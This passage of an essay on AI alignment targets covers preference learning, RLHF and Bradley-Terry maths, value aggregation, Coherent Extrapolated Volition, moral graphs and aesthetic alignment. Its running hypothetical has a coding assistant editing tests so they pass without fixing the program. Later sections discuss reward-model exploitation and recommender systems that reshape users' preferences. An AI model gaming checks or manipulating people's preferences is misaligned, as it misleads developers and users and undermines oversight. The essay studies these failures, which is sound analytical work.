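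To classify the trader this way, Shah and colleagues need a broad notion of knowledge. They call behaviour misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could predict it by training a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misaligned behaviour.

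None of this assumes that a model has human-like motives, such as malice or fear of being caught. Shah and colleagues compare intrinsic reasons to the unconscious biases that affect people's decisions. Their use of "knowing" is therefore broader than the ordinary one. They count a loan system as misaligned if part of it marks down applicants from minority groups, although few people would say the system knows it is discriminating. It also becomes hard to distinguish misalignment from mistakes. They classify an AI's serious recommendation of glue for pizza as a mistake, because the system failed to recognise sarcasm. But that failure presumably also has causes in the model and its training that its designers would not endorse.

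A narrower notion would suit the coding assistant better. The assistant knowingly departed from what the developer wanted if it had the information that she wanted the program fixed and that the edit would not fix it, but made the edit anyway. A probe showing that the model represented the correct totals would establish only part of this, since the model might still have misunderstood what she wanted.

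"Trying" is harder to define than "knowing", and Christiano accepted that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI. We can't just infer a system's aims from the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected people for having offspring, but people pursue many other things. A modest reading is that a system is trying to reach a result if it keeps finding new ways to reach it when someone blocks the old ones. If the developer locks the test files and the assistant alters the software that runs them, it was trying to get the tests to pass. If it instead goes back to work on the totals, it was more probably trying to fix the program.

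## Should an AI system be aligned with the preferences people state?

Most of the definitions so far compare an AI system with what somebody wants. In the coding assistant example, what the developer wants could mean the passing tests she asked for, the working program she had in mind, or whatever she would choose if she knew about the wrong invoices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for aligning a system that works for one person.

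| Target | The system does | What it asks of the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Get the tests to pass by tonight. Editing them complies. |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Repair the program, so that the original tests pass. |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests she prefers | It depends on her record. If she often switches off failing tests before a deadline, edit them. |
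| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Tell her that customers will get wrong invoices, since she would probably rather miss the deadline. |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Protect her business and her reputation, perhaps against her wishes. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | Consider the customers too, and refuse to overcharge them even if she would profit. |

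Gabriel finds problems with all of these. Literal obedience produces results like the edited tests, and intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences have the advantage that a system can observe what people do and respond without waiting for instructions, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour. A developer who switches off failing tests on Friday evenings may not care about tests, may know that those tests are faulty, or may just want to go home. Her past behaviour also gives little evidence of what she would want in an emergency she has never faced. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, sometimes want to harm or control others, and may limit what they want because they have learned not to expect more.

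Aligning a system with informed preferences would avoid errors that come from bad information, but a well-informed person can still be cruel. A system that served a person's interests would not help her harm herself, but it might help her steal. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with values, partly because moral principles can take the other targets into account. For instance, a system could follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm someone else.

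Stated preferences are what people say they want, including a rater's judgment that one answer is better than another. They have no separate row in this list, but they deserve attention because RLHF learns from them. They can differ from revealed preferences, as when a developer says she believes in thorough testing and then switches the tests off. Neither her statement nor her behaviour necessarily shows what she really wants, since she may be describing the engineer she would like to be, and she may have switched the tests off because she was having a bad week.

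### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has to turn people's rankings into numbers, and some facts about their preferences don't survive the conversion.

Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine answers at once and then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

The next step needs an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

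$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, A wins 95 per cent of the time. Conversely, if A wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, its reward is higher by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer would change nothing.

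To fit the reward model, $r_\phi$, researchers adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the comparisons. A comparison adds only 0.11 to this sum if the model gave the winner a 90 per cent chance, but 2.30 if it gave the winner a 10 per cent chance. The model therefore pays most for confident errors.

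Finally, they train the language model itself, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term rewards answers that score highly. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Even so, a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

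The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it leaves out the same things that assumption does.

### What a 60 to 40 split leaves out

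Suppose 100 raters each compare a short answer, A, with a detailed one, B, and 60 choose A. The reward model learns a difference in reward of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At least three different groups could have produced this result. Everyone might mildly favour A and choose it 60 per cent of the time. Alternatively, 60 people might always want A and 40 always want B. Or 20 people might want A while the other 80 don't mind, but have to choose and do so at random.

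| | Everyone mildly favours A | Two firm camps | Most people don't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reward difference | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A rater asked twice gives different answers | 48% | 0% | 40% |
| Raters choose "no preference" if they can | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The first two rows contain everything we can learn about this pair from standard preference data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall direction of preference but neither the amount of lasting disagreement nor the share of people with no strict preference. More raters wouldn't help, because if two populations produce the same split, any test that uses only these data to distinguish them must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

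The last two rows show how to recover the difference. Asking some raters the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise, and letting people abstain shows how many don't mind. Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which repeated answers were independent. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make mild preferences look firm.

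Training can also magnify the split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, which is about 58. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. That is fine if everyone mildly favours A. But if 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A and 40 per cent firmly prefer B, the 40 per cent almost always get the answer they rejected, and the system would do better to ask people which kind of answer they want.

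Comparisons also leave out how much people care. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two improvements, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Each wins close to 100 per cent of the time, so Bradley-Terry treats them as equally important. When training improves some answers at the expense of others, the data don't show which ones to protect. In one training run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, scores on the training measure rose on average but fell for 27 per cent of the prompts they followed.

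Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and raters reported that each took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This result is encouraging but not surprising, since the model was tested on the same kind of judgement it was trained on. The raters spent no real money, so the amounts are still stated preferences.

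A reward model also gets no information about who gave a rating or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the reward model in such cases represents the preferences of a "mythical user". They prove that serving this user can leave real users much less satisfied on average than they could have been.

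Sometimes no set of rewards fits people's preferences. People may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its tone. A would then need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A, which is impossible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the Bradley-Terry model.

Most of these are problems with particular ways of collecting and using preferences. A developer could fix several of them by asking better questions and still believe that the system should give people what they prefer.

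### The case for preferences

Preferences are easier to collect than interests or moral values, because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even if they could not have written either one. Preferences collected from some people can also help predict those of others. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by the group left out, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. All the contractors worked on the same project, so the result may not extend to the public.

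Following people's stated preferences also gives them a say over their own lives. Suppose a developer wants a rough program tonight for her own use and knows that it will break next week. A system that served her interests might insist on doing the job properly, but the company that trains the system would probably be the one deciding what her interests are. If the system follows her stated preference instead, the company doesn't have to decide what is good for her.

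The most ambitious argument concerns control. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Stuart Russell favours aligning AI with human preferences, which a system might learn through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, which Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the person and the machine share a goal, but the machine starts out unsure what it is, so it has a reason to let people correct it.

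For example, the coding assistant has a repair ready to release. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer would value the release at 10 points and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at −10. Releasing the repair is worth 4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and she knows the answer, she will approve a good release and stop a bad one. Asking is then worth 7 points on average, so the assistant does better by letting her stop it.

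The advantage disappears if the assistant is already certain what she wants, and it shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer more than 30 per cent of the time, an assistant that knows this does better by ignoring her.

This argument supports preferences more than the other targets. An assistant unsure about the developer's interests, rather than her preferences, would also have a reason to consult her. But it would have more reason to overrule her, because people are usually better judges of what they want than of what is good for them.

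The argument doesn't automatically apply to RLHF, even though RLHF also learns from preferences. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the policy to maximise that score as if it were certain. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores instead, which keeps some of the uncertainty. In their experiments, a model that avoided answers with uncertain scores was much less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

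### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have mistaken a source of evidence for the target. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four ideas:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a single numerical score can represent.
- A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises the expected value of such a score.
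- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Few researchers defend all four, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two. Smart and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of more basic values, norms and reasons, often when somebody asks. For example, a developer may prefer one explanation of a bug because she thinks it is correct, and would drop the preference if she learned that it was wrong. She cares about having a correct explanation, and her preference is evidence of that.

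Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single score can't always represent what matters to someone. A person choosing between a secure job and a year spent writing a novel may not prefer either. She isn't indifferent, though, because a slightly higher salary wouldn't settle the matter. A score can't represent her view, since it has to rank one option above the other or make them exactly equal. They accept that a learned score can work well for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They object to using one for an assistant that helps a person across her whole life.

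They propose that a system should meet the normative standards of its social role, rather than people's preferences. These are the standards for how someone in that role ought to act. A general-purpose assistant should therefore act as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is best. It puts a person's deeper values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

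For the coding assistant, the obvious standard is a good software engineer, who doesn't falsify tests and tells the client when a deadline is impossible. Under this standard, the developer's preferences don't decide everything, but they still matter a great deal, because an engineer who ignored what the client wanted would be a bad one.

The argument is perhaps most persuasive in its reinterpretation of RLHF. Raters usually judge which answer better meets a criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, for a user they have never met, rather than which answer they would like to receive themselves. The practice of Ouyang and colleagues supports this reading. They prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Changing the criterion would have made little sense if the contractors had simply been reporting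 their own tastes. OpenAI called the result alignment with "stated preferences", but its own instructions had shaped the judgements it was describing.

### Replies

A defender of preferences can answer that the word "preference" covers more than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow. If the developer wants an assistant that behaves like a good engineer, an assistant that does so satisfies her preference. This reply fails if she wants something else, for instance if she understands the consequences and still asks for false tests to deceive an auditor. The defender could justify refusing by counting the auditor's preferences as well, but would then have to say how much weight they get. An engineer's professional standards give a more direct reason to refuse.

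Standards can be as vague as values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as vague and proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people about actual choices and what guided them. The same method could make "a good assistant" more specific, but somebody would still have to judge whether particular answers meet the standard. If those judges compare answers in pairs and split 60 to 40, the reward difference is again 0.41, and the same information is missing even though the target has changed.

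Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferentism, but warns that if the negotiators hold harmful values, they may agree on standards that reflect those values. It proposes a fixed minimum standard that no negotiation can remove. That would prevent some bad agreements, but people would still have to agree on the minimum or have it imposed on them.

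Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem right that stated preferences are evidence of what an AI system should be aligned with, rather than the target of alignment, at least for systems with a broad role. For a narrow task that affects only the user, the distinction makes little practical difference, and the user's stated preference is usually the best evidence available.

### When the system changes what people want

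All of this assumes that people have their preferences before the system acts, but a system can also change those preferences. For example, a coding assistant that delivers quick passing results every evening for a year may teach a developer to stop caring about tests. She would then sincerely rate its work highly. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, satisfaction alone doesn't show whether a system has respected what people want or shaped it.

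Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. They let the reward function depend on a person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can alter. One natural objective then adds up the reward at each step $t$ as the person would judge it at that moment:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

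Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting situation. Suppose a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, so each later one scores +100. From the third step on, the total is higher than if the system had left him alone. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore to convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

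Planning fewer steps ahead would prevent this result, since the conversion takes three steps to produce a reward. It wouldn't prevent clickbait, which produces a reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later.

Another solution is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. That protects him if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system has an incentive to keep him believing and to win him back if he starts to doubt. Common training methods have a milder version of this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that they rely on preferences fixed when researchers collected the data, while users and the world keep changing.

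Judging by the person's final preferences is riskier still, because it ignores everything he wanted before then. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF may resemble this, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Raters can therefore prefer an answer because it flatters them or because its faults are hidden, as long as they are satisfied at the end.

They compare eight such objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Some encourage influence that people would object to, and others restrict the system so much that it can hardly act. The strictest one allows a strategy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Bob's two selves want opposite things, so under this objective the system can only do nothing. These small invented cases show that a system can have a reason to change people's preferences, but they don't show how often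 real systems do so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets a person's values grow and doesn't manipulate them. This ideal helps only if we can tell growth from manipulation, and we can't do that with the mathematics alone. Suppose the system gives Bob piano exercises instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first exercise, but comes to love playing and is glad of every one after that. The rewards could be exactly the same as for the conspiracy theories, −100 at first and then +100 each time, but most people would call the change education with the piano and manipulation with the conspiracy theories. To tell them apart, we need a view about which changes are good for a person, and people disagree about that.

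## Can moral values be the target when people disagree about them?

One way to tell education from manipulation is to ask what Bob would think of each change if he understood how it happened and had time to reflect. He would probably still be glad about the piano, but he might be appalled to learn why he came to believe in conspiracies. People who think the alignment target is deeper than preferences usually have a test like this in mind. We want some things that we would reject on reflection, so a system can fail us even when it gives us exactly what we want.

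### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed the most ambitious version of this idea, as a starting goal for a machine far more powerful than its makers. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky defines Fred's volition as what Fred would choose with the right information, and calls working it out extrapolation.

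Extrapolation can correct a person's motives as well as their factual mistakes. In a second case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, although Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become less hateful. More information about Steve might not change Fred's mind. Yudkowsky would therefore also extrapolate Fred's wish to be a better person, and the extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan. This goes further than the informed preferences on Gabriel's list, which can still be cruel.

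The full proposal does this for everyone. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree, though a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a confused preference of 60 per cent. If the predictions were too chaotic, the machine would stop and call a programmer or shut down. The whole procedure could also be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favoured another one.

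Yudkowsky preferred this to a written list of moral principles because he thought human values were too complex to list. He guessed that people have hundreds of drives. In his illustration, a programmer transfers ten of them to a machine and leaves out numbers 11 to 245. The machine then has no reason to protect anything that isn't on its list, so it might, for example, sacrifice people's liberty to keep them safe.

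This is often called the fragility of value, and it depends on how the values combine. Say a system has 245 units of effort to divide among 245 things people care about, and each contributes the square root of the effort it receives. An even division scores 245. A system that accounts for only ten of them puts 24.5 units into each and scores about 49, but one that leaves out a single thing still scores more than 244. If the contributions multiply instead of adding up, leaving out one brings the total to zero. Value is therefore fragile if more of the others can't make up for losing some things, such as liberty. That seems plausible for a few values, but much less so for all 245.

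Yudkowsky's argument was about lists that programmers write by hand. A language model trained on human writing has encountered far more of what people care about than ten principles could cover. But it may not act on what it has learned, as *Corrigibility* pointed out.

### Convergence, procedure and paternalism

People's values may not converge, however much they learn. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an encyclopedia entry, lists this among the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky, who made the proposal, considered a worse possibility, in which 80 per cent of people would converge on selfishness and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop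 the machine. But he also thought that even a good future would contain something horrifying to us, as the year 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. The judge therefore couldn't rely on shock to distinguish disaster from moral progress.

There is also no agreed procedure for extrapolation. Fred might reach one view if he studied history before trying to overcome his hatred, and another if he reversed the order. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might settle on different answers, and that the programmers' choice could have enormous effects. He hoped the extrapolation could compare the alternatives, but the programmers would still have to choose the procedure for comparing them.

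The proposal may also allow paternalism, since it lets a machine overrule what people say based on what they would say if they knew more. Yudkowsky thought that people shouldn't do this to one another, because they are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky applied a different standard to very powerful machines. He thought that a genie that warns someone about a fatal wish and then grants it has done something close to murder.

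As a safeguard, he suggested requiring more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent a harm. Later in the same essay, he decided that this rule might not belong in the starting procedure, because it could make the programmers' first mistakes harder to correct. The objection remains largely unanswered, because Fred has no way to check whether the machine's conclusion reflects his volition or merely conflicts with what he wants.

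### Asking people about their values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman took the less ambitious approach of asking people directly about their values. Their definition of a value excludes criteria that are merely a means to an end. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you need one that is open, but you may also look for one where the two of you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value by their definition.

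They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The process took about 15 minutes and had four steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule served, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct.
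2. The software merged cards that described the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moved from one value to another, such as from instilling discipline in a child to igniting his curiosity. Participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.
4. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that has itself attracted many arrows.

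The result, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97 per cent of participants produced a card. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The process also did better on these questions than a method in which 300 people voted on one another's written suggestions. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people took part, although these women had no extra votes.

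These results show that people with opposing politics can take part in such a process and accept the outcome as fair. They are weaker evidence that the process finds wiser values. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants the same two values with the story reversed would be useful. A participant whose value was not chosen may also think the outcome was fair without agreeing that the chosen value is wiser.

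One interview shows how the format can produce agreement. A participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", which asked ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to do so would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card would guide only its conversations with her, and she accepted it for fellow Christians. But the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses, and the card didn't record that she still disagreed with other religions.

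### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the same approach into a larger programme. Like Gabriel and Keeling, they think that matching an operator's intentions isn't enough, and they trace much of the problem to institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with friends, which a recommender system records as engagement, the company reports as daily active users, and investors see as quarterly revenue. By the last step, nobody is measuring connection. Full-stack alignment means aligning the institutions and the AI systems at the same time.

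To do this, they want "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another and why people hold them. Preference rankings leave out the reasons that might help two groups with opposite views on free speech reach an agreement, and written principles don't specify how a system should apply them to cases like the student's essay. A thick model might connect honesty and tact to a broader value, such as respect for the other person, that explains when each should come first.

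Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which constrains how people express themselves without deciding what they say. The comparison slightly understates the model's influence. The moral graph's interviewer asks people who state a rule what good the rule makes possible. Someone who believes that a command binds us because God gave it may have no answer, since on that view the command needn't serve any further good. Treating rules as ways to achieve something else is a moral position that many religious people would reject. The programme is also at an early stage, and its proponents describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

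### Three people and no winner

Even if we knew everyone's values perfectly, we would still have to combine them. Say a patient asks a medical chatbot about her chances of survival, and three people have to decide how it should respond. It can tell her the figures, ask whether she wants to hear them, or refer her to her doctor.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who puts honesty first | Tell | Ask | Refer |
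| Ben, who wants the patient to stay in control | Ask | Refer | Tell |
| Chloe, who wants an expert to explain the figures | Refer | Tell | Ask |

Chloe puts asking last because she thinks the question would frighten the patient and give the answer away.

The three then vote on two options at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer telling to asking, so telling wins by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer asking to referring, so asking wins by two to one. But Ben and Chloe prefer referring to telling, so referring wins by two to one. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the group prefers telling to asking, asking to referring, and referring to telling. Whatever the chatbot does, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

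If they hold two rounds of voting, the order in which they compare the options decides the result. If they vote between telling and asking first, telling wins and then loses to referring. If they vote between asking and referring first, asking wins and then loses to telling. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome, even without voting.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

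- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides the result.

Gabriel cites this work as an obstacle to building AI that simply adds up everyone's moral views. But many groups don't have cycles, and a group can also give up one of the theorem's conditions. For example, awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second gives up the third condition. Here that produces a three-way tie, which is consistent but doesn't determine what the chatbot should do.

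Knowing how strongly each person feels may help more. If Chloe only slightly prefers telling to asking, while Ben strongly objects to telling, asking first looks like a reasonable compromise. Arrow's theorem is about methods that use only rankings, which don't contain this information. However, someone then has to decide how to compare the strength of Ben's feelings with Chloe's. The three could also look for a new option, such as offering the patient a choice between hearing the figures now and discussing them with her doctor. The moral graph relies on finding values that reconcile others in this way. It still contained one small cycle, which the researchers left out of the ranking.

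The theorem doesn't prevent people from agreeing on limits either. Ana, Ben and Chloe would presumably all refuse to let the chatbot invent a reassuring figure.

### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel concludes from such disagreements that we shouldn't aim to find the true morality and build it into machines. Even if somebody found it, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, so a powerful AI system built on it would impose some people's values on others. He instead considers three ways that people who continue to disagree could choose principles fairly.

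The first approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the obvious candidate, since a Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal may all support a right not to be tortured. But the rights with the widest support mostly prohibit things, so they give an assistant little guidance about what to do. A review of 84 published codes of AI ethics also found that they converged on five principles, such as fairness and privacy, but differed considerably on what the principles meant.

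Another way is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people choosing this way would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The last way is to let people debate and vote. This gives principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't, although voting can bring back the cycles.

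*A Matter of Principle?*, by Gabriel and Keeling, develops this into the view that a system is aligned if it follows principles that a fair process would produce. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but argues that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Ana, Ben and Chloe, for example, would have to agree on who sets the agenda, whether the patient gets a vote, and whether hers should count for more because she has the most at stake. Their answers would probably depend on the values they already disagree about.

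Großmann is right that the problem moves, but it may become easier. People who disagree bitterly about abortion often accept the result of the same election without sharing a theory of fairness. But a fair process can still produce a bad result. Most people in the past accepted serious injustices, which is why Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. A process would therefore need a way to revise its conclusions.

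### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives up the idea that a system used by many people can be aligned with all of them. The more people we include, the fewer specific values they share, until only abstractions such as justice are left. LaCroix suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

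LaCroix's account borrows from economics, which has long studied how one person can get another to act on their behalf. It separates three sources of misalignment, or "axes". Its main example is predictive policing, where software forecasts crime to guide police patrols. The edited tests fit the same pattern.

| Axis | What goes wrong | Predictive policing | The edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The system pursues a poor proxy for the real goal | Past arrests stand in for crime | Passing tests stand in for a working program |
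| Information | People can't see or check what the system does | Residents can't inspect the forecasts | The developer sees that the tests pass but not how |
| Principals | People want different things, and only some of them have a say | Police use the system, while residents live with the extra patrols | The developer sets the task, while customers pay the invoices |

Problems on one axis can worsen problems on another. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so software that uses arrest records sends police back to the same areas. Residents of those areas have the best reason to object and the least power to correct the software. Progress on one axis can also create problems on another. Giving residents a say makes the objective harder to specify, and collecting more data about a neglected group may reduce that group's privacy.

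LaCroix uses the axes to show the limits of a fair process. Even if the police and every resident agreed on how to choose the software's goals, arrest records would still be a poor measure of crime, and residents might be unable to check the forecasts. LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general and affects more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because, unlike a general-purpose chatbot, it has a narrow task and few people disagree about what a correct answer is.

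The information axis needs care, because a system that nobody can inspect may still be doing exactly what people want. Opacity is a serious problem because it stops us from knowing whether the system is aligned, but it is a different problem from misalignment.

LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, which makes "aligned enough" difficult to apply. If developers could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal, the argument goes, they could already build a better proxy. This seems too strong, because residents could show that the software sends extra patrols to a street with no more burglaries than its neighbours, even though nobody has a complete definition of public safety.

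## Does alignment include aesthetic values?

A woman asks a chatbot for a short poem for her father's seventieth birthday. The poem mentions his garden and his terrible jokes, as she requested, and it harms nobody. But it isn't a good poem, because it compares his life to a journey and time to a river, as most of his birthday cards do.

Definitions of alignment that mention "human values" seem to include aesthetic values, since people value beauty and wit as well as honesty. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the usual framing of value alignment includes them because proposed solutions target all human values, not just moral ones. But Helliwell doesn't want AI to match our aesthetic values fully. According to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, the reason is that future AI might create aesthetic value by challenging human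 tastes.

Art history gives this some support. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) points out that people at first rejected Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art. A machine that painted only what the public liked at the time would have produced none of them. But people later came to admire these styles, so their history is a reason not to align AI with present taste, but not a reason to ignore human taste altogether.

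### Bad taste or lack of skill?

One could reply that the chatbot is just a mediocre poet. Under intent alignment, a system that tries to write a good poem and fails is not misaligned, just as a coding assistant is not misaligned because it can't find a bug. If every dull poem counted as misalignment, "misalignment" would mean little more than poor quality.

The case for calling the chatbot misaligned is stronger if it could have written a fresher poem but its training rewarded the stale one. That would be an outer alignment failure, and a more skilful model trained on the same signal might only write more polished clichés.

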